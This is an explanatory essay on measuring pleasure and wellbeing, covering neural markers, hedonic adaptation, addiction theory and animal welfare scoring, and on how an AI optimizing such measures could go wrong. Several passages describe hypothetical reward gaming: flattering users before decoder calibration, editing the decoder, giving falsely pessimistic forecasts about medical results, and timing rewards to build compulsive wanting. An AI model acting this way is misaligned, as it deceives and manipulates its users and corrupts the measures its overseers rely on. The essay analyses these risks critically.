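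Kragel and colleagues applied their signature to scans of 19 people who had received naloxone or a placebo. The drug lowered the signature's score for erotic pictures by about half a standard deviation, roughly as much as it lowered people's ratings. Neither the score nor the ratings fell reliably for money. The drug, the task and the number of people match Buchel's experiment, so the data are probably the same. The result shows that the signature responds to opioid blockade, but it probably doesn't independently confirm that naloxone reduces pleasure.

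Positron emission tomography (PET) measures receptors more directly, but its results have been less clear. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues, 2025), 15 women had one PET scan while listening to their favorite music and another without music on a different day. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to mu-opioid receptors. When the brain releases its own opioids, they occupy some of the receptors, so less of the tracer can attach. If music releases opioids, less tracer should have attached during the music, but more attached in many regions, including the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex. Putkinen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether opioid activity went up or down, and that the increase in attached tracer may reflect general arousal.

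They put more weight on a second finding, that women who reported more chills while listening had less bound tracer in the right accumbens (a correlation of −0.52), as would happen if intense pleasure released opioids there. With only 15 people, the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The researchers also used the amount of bound tracer during the music, not the change from the silent scan, so the correlation may only reflect that women who always have fewer available receptors are more prone to chills. One drug study found that an opioid blocker made music less enjoyable, but two later ones did not. A developer who wanted to use the tracer as a marker of musical pleasure would not know whether a system should try to raise or lower it.

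### Electrodes and "pleasure centers"

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds called these sites pleasure centers and observed that hungry rats often ignored food to keep stimulating themselves. By his final publication, in 1977, he considered it an open question whether pleasure was what the sites had in common.

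In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a common site for self-stimulation, makes rats eat more by making food more pleasant. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but it did not increase their liking reactions to sugar. Some rats even gaped at the sugar as if it were bitter.

The stimulation might still have felt good in itself, and only human patients could report whether it did. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients, including B-19, the young man who protested when doctors took his button away. B-19 had depression and suicidal thoughts, and Heath also aimed to change his sexual orientation, which doctors now recognize as unethical. The electrode was in or near the accumbens. Berridge and Kringelbach observe that the stimulation never replaced sex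 for B-19. It made him want sex more, just as it made him want to press the button.

Better evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and severe depression. Thomas Schlaepfer and his colleagues reported in 2008 that patients with electrodes in the accumbens usually could not tell whether the current was on. When the doctors switched it on for one man, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. The researchers saw no sign that the stimulation itself was pleasant.

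In another case, a woman had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a target for treating Parkinson's disease. At first, she behaved as if she were in love with two of her neurologists, and later she went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed her sons were conspiring to take her money.

Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most "pleasure electrodes" produced wanting, which observers and perhaps the patients mistook for pleasure. They accept that some electrodes may produce pleasure, and that others relieve pain, anxiety or depression. Relief makes any marker harder to use, because a patient whose pain stops will feel much better even if the stimulation adds no pleasure.

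### Choosing experiences that raise the marker

An AI system told to raise a neural marker of pleasure could search for experiences that activate it. These experiences would probably feel pleasant as long as they resembled the ones used to build the *decoder*, the software that turns brain activity into a score. A wider search could find experiences that raise the score without feeling pleasant, and how easily it did so would depend on the decoder's formula.

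Suppose a simple decoder's score is 0.6 times the activity in region A, which tracks liking, plus 0.4 times the activity in region B, which tracks wanting. A good meal that raises both regions by 1 scores 1. A slot machine that raises B by 4 and leaves A unchanged scores 1.6, so a system maximizing this score would choose the slot machine. Kragel and colleagues' formula would rank the meal first, at 0.98 against 0.55, because the meal's pattern of activity matches the decoder's weights more closely. But the formula ignores the strength of the activity, so it would give faint and intense pleasures with the same pattern the same score, apart from measurement noise.

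Training an AI to maximize pleasure as measured by brain scans is impractical for now because a person has to lie still in a scanner. Electrodes on the scalp are cheaper, and some studies have found that people who report greater wellbeing have more activity in the left prefrontal cortex than in the right. Other studies have found similar activity on both sides, so this difference is a weak substitute for a scan.

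### Stimulating the brain directly

Brain stimulation that raises a neural marker of pleasure doesn't increase pleasure itself unless it reaches tissue that causes pleasure. The sites that people and rats have stimulated most eagerly seem to produce wanting rather than pleasure, so a system that judged its success by how often people pressed a button to stimulate them would repeat Olds's mistake of treating self-stimulation as evidence of pleasure.

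Aiming for a hotspot would be difficult. If hotspots scale with brain size, a human one would be about a cubic centimeter, but confirming its location would require experiments that interfere with healthy people's brains. A small error could matter, since opioids in the coldspot reduce liking in rats. Hotspots are also known mainly for amplifying the pleasure of a sweet taste, and nobody has shown that they can produce pleasure when nothing pleasant is happening.

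The surroundings can change the result too. In some parts of the rat accumbens, the same injection of a drug that blocks the chemical messenger glutamate makes rats eat eagerly in a quiet, familiar room but behave fearfully under bright lights and loud rock music. A system therefore could not choose a stimulation setting once and assume that the effect would stay pleasant.

Existing devices are medical treatments, and some now respond to brain activity automatically. In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Medtronic deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease that adjusts its current according to a brain signal related to movement symptoms. Doctors can check those symptoms by watching the patient move. A device that adjusted itself to maximize pleasure would need a comparable signal for pleasure in one person's brain, and none of the human studies above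 provides one.

### Changing the decoder

A system could also raise its score by changing the decoder, which would not affect the person. The crudest way is to edit the weights, but a subtler way could arise during ordinary maintenance. Brain signals differ between people and can drift over time, so developers would need to recalibrate a decoder, most likely against the user's own ratings. If an assistant flattered the user just before each calibration session, the ratings would be high, and the decoder would learn to treat the user's ordinary brain activity as a sign of great pleasure. Later scores would then be higher.

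A decoder trained on ratings reproduces their errors even if nobody manipulates it. Most of the pleasure studies behind Kragel and colleagues' signature relied on ratings to confirm that people had enjoyed themselves or found the images appealing. In Buchel's experiment, the men rated money as more pleasant than erotic pictures, although the pictures produced more sweat and stronger brain responses. Buchel and colleagues suspect that embarrassment lowered the ratings of the pictures, but they could not rule out a real difference in pleasure. A decoder trained on those ratings would predict more pleasure from money than from the pictures.

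Drug experiments can test whether a neural marker tracks liking while depending less on what people say. In rats, a true marker of liking should rise after an opioid injection in a hotspot and stay the same after a dopamine-stimulating one. Researchers could run a weaker version in people with naloxone and L-DOPA. The naloxone results would be hard to interpret because the drug may also reduce wanting. A rise after L-DOPA with no change in people's enjoyment would be easier to interpret, because the marker would almost certainly reflect some wanting.

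## Hedonic adaptation and escalating stimulation

Even a neural marker that tracked liking perfectly would be hard to keep raising because of *hedonic adaptation*, the fading of a pleasure or displeasure when its cause is repeated or continues. A song that delights someone on Monday may be only pleasant by Friday, and the relationship-seeking chatbots similarly lost some of their appeal within a month. A system rewarded for delight would then have to change something to keep its score up.

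### An equation for momentary happiness

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and had them choose 150 times between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. They finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end than at the start.

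The equation that best explained their ratings was:

Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over every choice j up to the current one, t. The constant w0 is the person's baseline mood. CR is the amount a person received by choosing the certain option, EV is the expected value (average payout) of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual payout minus the expected value. The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how strongly CR, EV and RPE affect happiness.

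The forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of older events. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five choices ago had about 8 percent of the effect of £1 received just now (0.61^5 ≈ 0.08). This is why the volunteers' money could accumulate while their happiness did not.

All three weights were positive on average, so expectations affect happiness in two opposite ways. A gamble with a good expected value makes people happier while they wait, and this held even when the experiment hid half of the outcomes. But the same expectation makes the outcome less of a pleasant surprise. Winning nothing disappoints someone who could have won £2 and pleases someone who could have lost £2. Because w3 was larger than w2, high expectations reduce happiness overall once the outcome is known.

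The equation accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in a typical volunteer's ratings. The pattern also appeared in a smartphone game with 18,420 unpaid players, so a small sample or a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it. FORRT's replication database entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, reports that a preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the results.

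The equation describes how people say they feel overall, not how much they like the money. It may also need revising. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed people's errors in predicting how likely a reward was, which they needed for learning, rather than the size of the reward. If that holds elsewhere, bigger prizes alone may not keep people happy.

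### Why the stimulus has to keep growing

The odds in Rutledge's experiment stayed the same throughout. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would adapt to lasting improvements by continuing to update their expectations, but they did not test this. Under the learning rule given earlier, an expectation V moves toward the reward r by a fraction α of the error at each step, so the error would shrink after a lasting improvement.

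Suppose a system tries to hold the prediction error, r − V, at a constant level d. At each step the expectation rises by α × d, so the reward must rise by the same amount to stay d ahead of it. After n steps:

r = r(start) + n × α × d

If α is 0.1 and d is 1, the reward must rise by 0.1 at every step, so after 100 steps it is 10 units higher than at the start. For someone who adapts five times as fast, the reward must rise by 50 units over the same 100 steps.

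Stopping the escalation is unpleasant. Suppose the expectation starts at 0 and the reward at 1, so that after 100 steps the expectation is 10 and the reward is 11. If the system keeps the reward at 11, the error shrinks by 10 percent at each step and soon almost disappears. If the system returns to the original reward of 1, the error is −9, a disappointment nine times as large as any pleasant surprise before it.

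The rule also limits how much pleasant surprise a system can produce in total. Every step moves the expectation by α times the error, so adding up the errors gives:

Total error = (V at the end − V at the start) / α

As long as experience alone changes expectations, the total can keep growing only if expectations keep rising.

### Cheaper ways to raise the score

A system that cannot keep increasing the reward has other options. The table compares five strategies over 100 steps, with α = 0.1 and an initial expectation of 0.

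| Strategy | Average reward | Total prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward of 1 every time | 1 | 10 |
| A reward that starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 each step | 5.95 | 100 |
| Rewards that alternate between 2 and 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| A reward of 1, from a new activity every 10 steps | 1 | 65 |
| A reward of 1, with the expectation talked back down to 0 after every step | 1 | 100 |

Talking down expectations works as well as escalation with about a sixth of the reward. In Rutledge's equation, a gloomy forecast lowers happiness until the outcome arrives, but a sufficiently bad forecast can still raise happiness overall. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that announces a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay and then a delay of one hour. Suppose the weights on expected value (w2) and prediction error (w3) are 2 and 4 per hour, and that the alternative to the long delay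 was no delay. The expected value is −3 hours and the prediction error is +2, so the effect on happiness is 2 × (−3) + 4 × 2 = +2. Without the warning, the same one-hour delay would have an effect of −4.

An assistant rewarded for its users' mood could learn the same trick, for example by warning them that a medical result will probably be bad. Users would eventually notice that its forecasts were too pessimistic and discount them, but they might not notice a slight bias for a long time.

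Alternating deprivation with reward produces slightly less total surprise than a steady reward. But every second step brings a prediction error of about +1, however long the alternation continues, so a system that asks for ratings only after the rewarded steps would appear to have overcome adaptation. A messaging app could create this alternation by holding back replies and delivering them together. Real deprivation can also make the reward more pleasurable, as hunger does with food.

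Novelty works because people have not yet formed an expectation about a new activity. The opposite process is habituation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes how a reward that at first strengthens a behavior can lose its effect when it is repeated. Variety is the most benign of these strategies, and most people would choose some of it for themselves. But it works less well if people generalize. Someone who has enjoyed nine restaurants recommended by an assistant will expect to enjoy the tenth because the assistant recommended it.

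### What does not fade

Only the prediction-error term in Rutledge's equation disappears when rewards become fully predictable. The baseline w0 is constant, and the terms for certain rewards and expected values depend on how large the rewards are, whether or not they are surprising. If someone receives a certain reward c at every step, their happiness settles at:

w0 + w1 × c / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.61, this is about 2.6 × w1 × c above the baseline. So in the equation, a steady supply of good things has a lasting effect, and a system could raise happiness without escalating the stimulation. But Rutledge's volunteers made all their choices in a single session, so we can't tell from the equation whether the effect would last for years.

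Studies of major life events suggest that people adapt over years, but often incompletely. In papers published in 2003 and 2004, the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues analyzed 15 years of survey answers from more than 24,000 people in Germany. On average, people became more satisfied with their lives around the time they married and then drifted back toward their earlier level. Reactions varied considerably, and the people who reacted most strongly were often still far from their earlier level years later. People who lost a job recovered only part of their earlier satisfaction on average, even after they found work again.

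The effects of good fortune can last too. In 2020, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on a survey of Swedish lottery players taken 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Because chance decides who wins among players with the same number of tickets, this is stronger evidence that money caused the difference than a comparison between rich and poor people.

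These studies mostly measure life evaluation, which can change even when people's days are just as pleasant as before. A newly married person whose rating falls back may be enjoying the marriage as much as ever but judging it by a higher standard. Still, the job-loss results suggest that a system could do more lasting good by helping people out of bad circumstances than by arranging pleasant surprises. That help would add little to the system's score if the score measured only how people felt in the next hour.

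### Why people may adapt at all

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation might be useful. They simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and gave each one a subjective reward made up of three parts:

Subjective reward = A × r + B × (r − expectation) + C × (r − aspiration)

The objective reward, such as food, is r. The expectation is what the agent has learned to predict for that action, so it adapts. The aspiration is a standard that the researchers set. The weights A, B and C differed between agents. Dubey and colleagues judged each agent's performance only by how much objective reward it collected.

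In one simulation, agents searched a small grid for food that moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned only from objective reward collected an average of 840 units. Those that learned from the gap between reward and expectation collected 1,483, those that used an aspiration collected 2,669, and those that used both expectation and aspiration collected 2,846. The objective-reward agents stored such a high value for the old food site that they kept returning to it after the food moved. The others stored lower values and received a strong negative signal when the food disappeared, so they moved on sooner.

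Dubey and colleagues connected their simulations to psychology by treating an agent's subjective reward as its happiness. By that definition, agents whose subjective reward depended on expectations had a few small boosts in happiness when they first found the food, then stayed level. In another simulation, where ten options kept changing in value, the agents that collected the most objective reward had an aspiration that rose at every step, and their subjective reward kept falling. When all ten options were nearly equally good, comparing rewards with an aspiration lowered subjective reward without improving performance.

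Dubey and colleagues liken the rising-aspiration agents to people who want without liking, but acknowledge that their model blurs that distinction. It represents reward with one number, whereas psychologists distinguish at least wanting and liking. The simulations also cannot show that human habituation evolved because it helps people notice when they could be doing better. If it did, an AI system that kept someone's expectations permanently low would interfere with that function. In the simulations, agents with very low expectations or aspirations had high subjective rewards but performed poorly.

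### Feelings that produce their opposites

An older theory, from Solomon and Corbit's *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974), explains adaptation without appealing to expectations. It holds that the brain automatically counteracts strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. In the standard version, a stimulus triggers a first reaction, the a-process, which is the same size every time. The a-process triggers an opposing b-process, which starts out weak and outlasts the a-process. Repetition makes the b-process stronger and longer, and disuse weakens it.

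Suppose the a-process of a thrilling game is worth +10. On the first evening the b-process might be −2, so the player feels +8 during the game and −2 for a while afterward. After 50 evenings the b-process might be −8, so the player feels +2 during the game and −8 afterward. Solomon (1980) describes this pattern in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* as habituation followed by withdrawal. By the same logic, an unpleasant experience such as a cold swim should leave a pleasant aftereffect that grows with repetition.

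This pattern would mislead a developer who collects ratings only during use. The ratings would fall from 8 to 2 but remain positive, and most of the harm would come after people stopped playing. People could even return more often, because playing again relieves the bad feeling. Regular breaks would weaken the b-process, so a game that people played less often might give them more pleasure in total.

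The theory has fared less well as an explanation of addiction, its most common use. If people took drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, getting them through withdrawal should cure them. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that many people relapse without any distress, sometimes months after they stopped. Cocaine can be highly addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are often mild and short. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid feeling bad, but argue that this is not the main problem in addiction.

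### Wanting that grows

Their own explanation is *sensitization*, a lasting increase in wanting after repeated exposure. Robinson and Berridge first published the theory in 1993. Repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drugs and their cues, and this change can last for months or years after they stop. Because dopamine drives wanting, not liking, the theory implies that a susceptible person will want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

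Many accounts of incentive-sensitization theory say that liking declines as wanting grows. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014), for example, describes the theory as predicting more wanting and less liking. Robinson and Berridge say that the theory does not require liking to decline and that there is little evidence that it usually does in addiction. They accept some blame for the misunderstanding because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking going down. In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. The gap between wanting and liking widens whether liking falls or stays stable, because wanting rises.

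Rats that could take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses became more sensitized, and behaved more like addicts, than rats with continuous access for six or more hours a day. Uncertainty has a similar effect. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward. A system that tries to keep pleasant surprises coming by alternating deprivation with reward, or by making rewards unpredictable, would therefore create conditions that strengthen wanting in animals.

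Most of this evidence concerns drugs, and some researchers dispute whether the theory covers opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does. It is less certain whether ordinary products can sensitize people. Robinson and Berridge now believe that some vulnerable people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without any drug, citing scans in which cues for these activities produce unusually strong responses in the brain's reward circuits.

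Gambling is a useful test because no drug is involved. Linnet reviews one study in which 15 people with gambling disorder had stronger responses than 16 others in the ventral striatum when they expected to win money. In another, 12 people with the disorder had weaker responses than 12 others when they won. Linnet interprets this as more wanting and less liking, but the claim about liking is doubtful. Activity in the ventral striatum is a poor measure of liking, as the evidence on neural markers showed, and the first study found no difference between the groups when they won. The groups were also small, and scans of people who already have the disorder cannot show whether gambling changed their brains or their brains made them prone to gambling.

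Sensitization does not happen to everyone. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 percent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, sex, hormones, past stress and the setting in which people take a drug affect susceptibility. Cues also trigger wanting in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. A survey that asks people how much they want something when it is unavailable could therefore miss most of the wanting.

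These differences can make happiness measures diverge even when a product never changes. Suppose 100 people start playing a game for five hours a week each, and all of them enjoy it. A year later, 60 have grown bored and left, 20 still play five hours, and 20 have become sensitized and play 15. Nobody enjoys an hour of play more than they did at first. The average time per remaining player has doubled from 5 hours to 10, but the total has fallen from 500 hours to 400. A system that learned from the remaining players' behavior would learn mostly from the sensitized ones, who account for 300 of the 400 hours.

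## How animal welfare science combines indicators

When a person's ratings, habits and bodily signals disagree, researchers can ask more questions, but they can't question cows, pigs or hens, whose signs of welfare often disagree too. One cow may be well fed and free of disease but shrink from people who approach her, while another with a sore foot grazes calmly. *Aggregation of measures to produce an overall assessment of animal welfare* notes that some researchers have proposed single measures of welfare, such as corticosteroids, which are stress hormones. But it describes welfare as a combination of freedom from suffering, good biological functioning and positive experiences, and no single measure covers all three.

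### Which indicators track wanting and liking

*Wanting, liking and welfare* (Gygax, 2017) defines wanting as the motivation behind a behavior and liking as the animal's assessment of how the behavior turned out. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the main kinds of indicator based on these definitions, not a measured result.

| Indicator | What researchers record | What it mainly tracks |
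|---|---|---|
| Health and body condition | Injuries, disease, thinness | Causes of good and bad feelings, not wanting or liking |
| Stress hormones | Corticosteroids in blood or saliva | Arousal |
| Preference and consumer-demand tests | What the animal chooses, and how hard it will work for it | Wanting, mixed with learned expectations |
| Judgment-bias tests | How the animal responds to an ambiguous cue | Expectations, influenced by mood |
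| Observers' ratings of demeanor | How content, bored or fearful the animals look | Valence and arousal, as people perceive them |

Taste reactivity, the facial method that Berridge's laboratory used, measures liking more directly, but it only works for tastes.

In a preference test, an animal might choose between straw and a rubber mat. In a consumer-demand test, researchers make a resource harder to reach, for example by making a door heavier, to find out how much effort the animal will make to get it. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want*, values such tests but denies that they are "simple, direct, or value-free", because the researcher's assumptions limit what an animal can show that it wants. For example, a test that offers a hen two cages cannot show whether she would prefer a field.

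These tests also measure liking only if animals like what they work for. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* gives an influential definition of a reward as anything an animal will work for, and holds that rewards produce positive feelings. If both are right, the electric current that Olds's rats worked for must have felt good, which is doubtful.

Anticipation has the same ambiguity. *A concept of welfare based on reward evaluating mechanisms in the brain* (2001) proposes assessing the state of animals' reward systems by how they behave before an expected reward. In *Anticipatory Behavior for a Mealworm Reward in Laying Hens*, an opioid blocker reduced hens' anticipation of a mealworm but not how much ordinary feed they ate. Opioids affect both wanting and liking, so the result cannot show which of the two the hens' anticipation reflected.

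A judgment-bias test needs no reward at the moment of measurement. Researchers might teach an animal that a high tone brings food and a low tone brings something unpleasant, then play a tone in between. An animal that reacts as though food is coming is treated as optimistic. The test relies on the assumption that animals in a bad mood interpret ambiguity pessimistically. According to *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare*, this pessimism could in turn worsen the mood.

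Gygax argues that reaching their goals matters more for animals' welfare than avoiding unpleasant stimuli, because animals like or dislike the results of what they do. On this view, evidence of wanting is still useful because it shows which goals an animal has, but it doesn't show whether reaching them satisfies the animal.

### From measurements to a score

The best-known attempt to combine such evidence is Welfare Quality, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2009 and covered cattle, pigs and poultry. Its *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) describes how to assess a dairy farm, which takes about 4.4 hours for 25 cows and 7.7 hours for 200. The assessor's measurements feed into 12 criteria, grouped under four principles.

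| Principle | Criteria | Examples of measurements on dairy farms |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of prolonged hunger; absence of prolonged thirst | Share of very lean cows; number and cleanliness of drinkers |
| Good housing | Comfort around resting; thermal comfort; ease of movement | Time a cow takes to lie down; days spent tethered |
| Good health | Absence of injuries; absence of disease; absence of pain caused by management | Lameness; coughing; dehorning without pain relief |
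| Appropriate behavior | Social behavior; other behavior; good relationship with humans; positive emotional state | Head butts; days at pasture; how close a stranger can get; observers' ratings |

The project's researchers preferred to measure the animals themselves, because good facilities do not guarantee good welfare. They used measures of facilities or management only where no animal-based measure was good enough. They had no usable measure of thermal comfort for dairy cows, so in practice the cows are assessed on 11 criteria.

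The first step converts the measurements for each criterion into a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither good nor bad. For lameness, the assessor calculates an index:

Index = 100 − (2 × % moderately lame + 7 × % severely lame) / 7

A curve then turns the index into a score. The researchers fitted their curves to the judgments of experts, who had scored imaginary farms and did not treat every extra sick animal as equally bad. A herd with no lame cows scores 100, one with 5 percent severely lame cows scores about 68, and one with 20 percent moderately lame and 10 percent severely lame scores about 34. The first few lame cows therefore lower a farm's score the most. The lameness score is then combined with a score for skin injuries.

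Positive emotional state is the only criterion that directly concerns pleasant feelings. An observer watches the herd for up to 20 minutes, then rates it on 20 words, such as "content", "bored" and "playful", by marking a 125-millimeter line for each. A weighted sum combines the marks, with "irritable" weighted about 20 times as heavily as "playful", so the rating is more sensitive to bad moods than to play. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023) report in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* that other researchers have doubted the reliability and validity of these ratings.

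### Limiting compensation with the Choquet integral

The second step combines the criteria into a score for each principle. An average would let a farm make up for thirsty cows by feeding them well. *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* reports that most people reject such trade-offs, so the project used a *Choquet integral*, a weighted aggregation that limits how far a good score can offset a bad one.

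The method starts from the lowest score and adds only part of the gap between it and the next lowest. With two criteria, the formula is:

Principle score = lower score + capacity × (higher score − lower score)

The *capacity* is a weight between 0 and 1 that belongs to the criterion with the higher score. For good feeding on dairy farms, it is 0.12 for hunger and 0.27 for thirst. (High scores mean an *absence* of hunger or thirst.)

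| Hunger score | Thirst score | Average | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 + 0.27 × 50 = 38.5 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 25 + 0.12 × 50 = 31 |

The three farms have the same average, but the Choquet integral gives the balanced one the highest score. With the integral, the gain from an improvement also depends on which score is lower. If thirst has the lower score, each extra point on thirst adds 0.88 points to the principle score, and each extra point on hunger adds 0.12.

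With three criteria, the method adds two gaps. Suppose a farm scores 25 for pain, 50 for injuries and 75 for disease. The pair of criteria above the lowest, injuries and disease, has a capacity of 0.42, and disease alone has a capacity of 0.24. The score for good health is:

25 + 0.42 × (50 − 25) + 0.24 × (75 − 50) = 41.5

The capacities were based on consultations with animal and social scientists, who considered disease more important than injuries, for example. But Botreau, Veissier and Perny (2009) report in *Overall assessment of animal welfare* that members of the public in 55 focus groups across seven European countries rejected the idea that some criteria matter more than others. The protocol's developers acknowledge that nobody knows how important each criterion is to the animals themselves.

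### From four principles to one class

The last step places the farm in one of four classes. The official thresholds have a five-point tolerance, which Lardy and colleagues build into the working thresholds below.

| Class | Minimum on every principle | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50 | At least 75 on two principles |
| Enhanced | 15 | At least 50 on two principles |
| Acceptable | 5 | At least 15 on three principles |
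| Not classified | Farms that miss the conditions above | |

Botreau and colleagues compared five sets of classification rules on 69 dairy farms in Austria, Germany and Italy. Requiring a farm to reach a class's full target on all four principles left 51 percent unclassified. Under the rules the project adopted, 14 percent were unclassified, 67 percent were acceptable and none were excellent. Unlike the strictest rules, the adopted rules also matched the general impressions of observers who had visited 44 of the farms. The classes therefore partly reflect what farms can realistically achieve.

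Botreau and colleagues saw that fixed thresholds could mislead farmers. In their example, a farm scores 35 on feeding, 55 on housing, 20 on health and 50 on behavior. Raising health from 20 to 54 would be a major improvement but would not move the farm into the enhanced class, whereas raising behavior from 50 to 55 would. (The example ignores the five-point tolerance, but the same problem arises with thresholds five points lower.) A farmer who cared only about the class would therefore improve behavior and leave the cows' health as it was.

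### How the drinkers came to dominate

In *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014) tested whether a few measures could predict a farm's overall welfare class and so shorten the visit. They carried out full assessments on 92 dairy farms in England and Wales, all of which were classed as acceptable or enhanced. The thirst criterion alone predicted the class correctly for 88 percent of the farms, and adding more measures generally did not improve the predictions. An assessor checking only thirst could in theory have finished in 15 minutes.

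Whether 88 percent is impressive depends on how evenly the farms were split between the two classes, since always guessing the more common class would be right at least half the time. Heath and colleagues did not recommend the shortcut. They concluded that the aggregation had unintentionally given thirst so much influence, and that this damaged the credibility of the whole system.

Thirst is hard to see in an animal until it is severe, so the protocol has the assessor inspect the drinkers instead. A farm scores 100 if it has enough clean drinkers and each cow can use at least two, 32 if there are enough but they are dirty, and 3 if there are too few. A farm with a thirst score of 3 can reach at most 3 + 0.12 × 97 ≈ 14.6 on good feeding. It needs 15 on every principle to be rated enhanced, so high scores for health, comfort or pasture cannot make up for having too few drinkers.

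Plentiful clean drinkers can also hide hunger in a farm's score. The scoring limits how much one criterion can compensate for another, but a farm with a thirst score of 100 reaches 50 on good feeding even if 18 percent of its cows are very lean.

The disease score has the opposite weakness. The protocol sorts symptoms into eight areas and counts how many areas exceed a warning or alarm threshold. Lardy and colleagues point out that a herd in which half the cows have mastitis, a painful infection of the udder, and no other disease still scores 64.5. The alarm threshold for mastitis is 17.5 percent, so the score would be the same at 18 percent as at 100 percent, and a farmer who reduced mastitis from 50 percent to 20 would not raise it.

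*Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality scores to changing values* found that the drinker measures influenced the scores far more than mortality or lameness did, and attributed this to how the measures were aggregated and how many went into each score. Drinkers alone determine one of the two criteria for feeding, whereas ten symptoms share one of the three criteria for health. Grouping the measures this way gave them weights that nobody had chosen. The original project had no time for a sensitivity analysis, which would have revealed this before anyone used the scores.

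The finding seems to hold in other countries. *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds* describes a Dutch study in which better water provision was the most effective way for low-ranking herds to rise a class, while other improvements did little. Still, a shortage of drinkers may be a real and common problem. *A weak point analysis of welfare in Danish dairy herds* applied this protocol and another to 60 herds, and insufficient water was the main concern under both. This supports inspecting drinkers, but not basing a herd's class on them.

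Lardy and colleagues propose that the score for drinkers rise gradually with the length of trough per cow instead of jumping at thresholds. They would also combine the three worst disease scores with a Choquet integral, so that healthy lungs could no longer offset diseased udders. The new model reduced the influence of the drinkers and increased that of disease. It agreed with experts' overall judgments slightly better than the old model on 44 farms (p = 0.061, just short of the usual significance threshold) and equally well on 60 others. Closer agreement is weak evidence of better welfare scores, because the models were compared with expert opinion and not with the cows' own experience.

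### The Five Domains model

The Five Domains model avoids many of these problems by not calculating an overall score. Three of its domains cover physical conditions: nutrition, environment and health. The fourth covers behavior, and the fifth covers the feelings that the other four produce. An assessor infers specific feelings, such as thirst, pain or playfulness, from the physical and behavioral evidence and reports each one separately.

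*Operational Details of the Five Domains Model* also describes how the domains interact. Animals with strong negative feelings from hunger, illness or injury usually do not engage in rewarding behavior, even when they have the chance. Giving toys to a pig in pain may therefore achieve little. Some good things have little effect until the worst problem is solved, which is a reason to limit compensation whatever one's ethical views.

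Because the welfare model doesn't combine its indicators into a total, it has no hidden weighting to exploit, and disagreements between indicators stay visible. But when one farm does better on health and another on behavior, the model doesn't determine which has better welfare overall. Assessors have to decide, and they may disagree. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so the welfare model could help people review the system's results but could not serve as its target.

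### What carries over to AI

The Choquet integral could combine happiness measures as easily as welfare criteria, and the next section discusses such rules. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the use of animal-based measures*, from the European Union's food safety agency, concludes that an overall classification of welfare needs a wide range of measures. The measures are most useful when they come from different sources. A vet's examination, an animal's reaction to an approaching stranger and an observer's rating are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason, whereas clicks, viewing time and return visits might be.

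The other lesson is to measure outcomes rather than inputs. An assessor can count the drinkers on a farm, an input, without learning whether any cow is thirsty. Similarly, counting the conversations held by an assistant meant to reduce loneliness doesn't show whether its users are less lonely.

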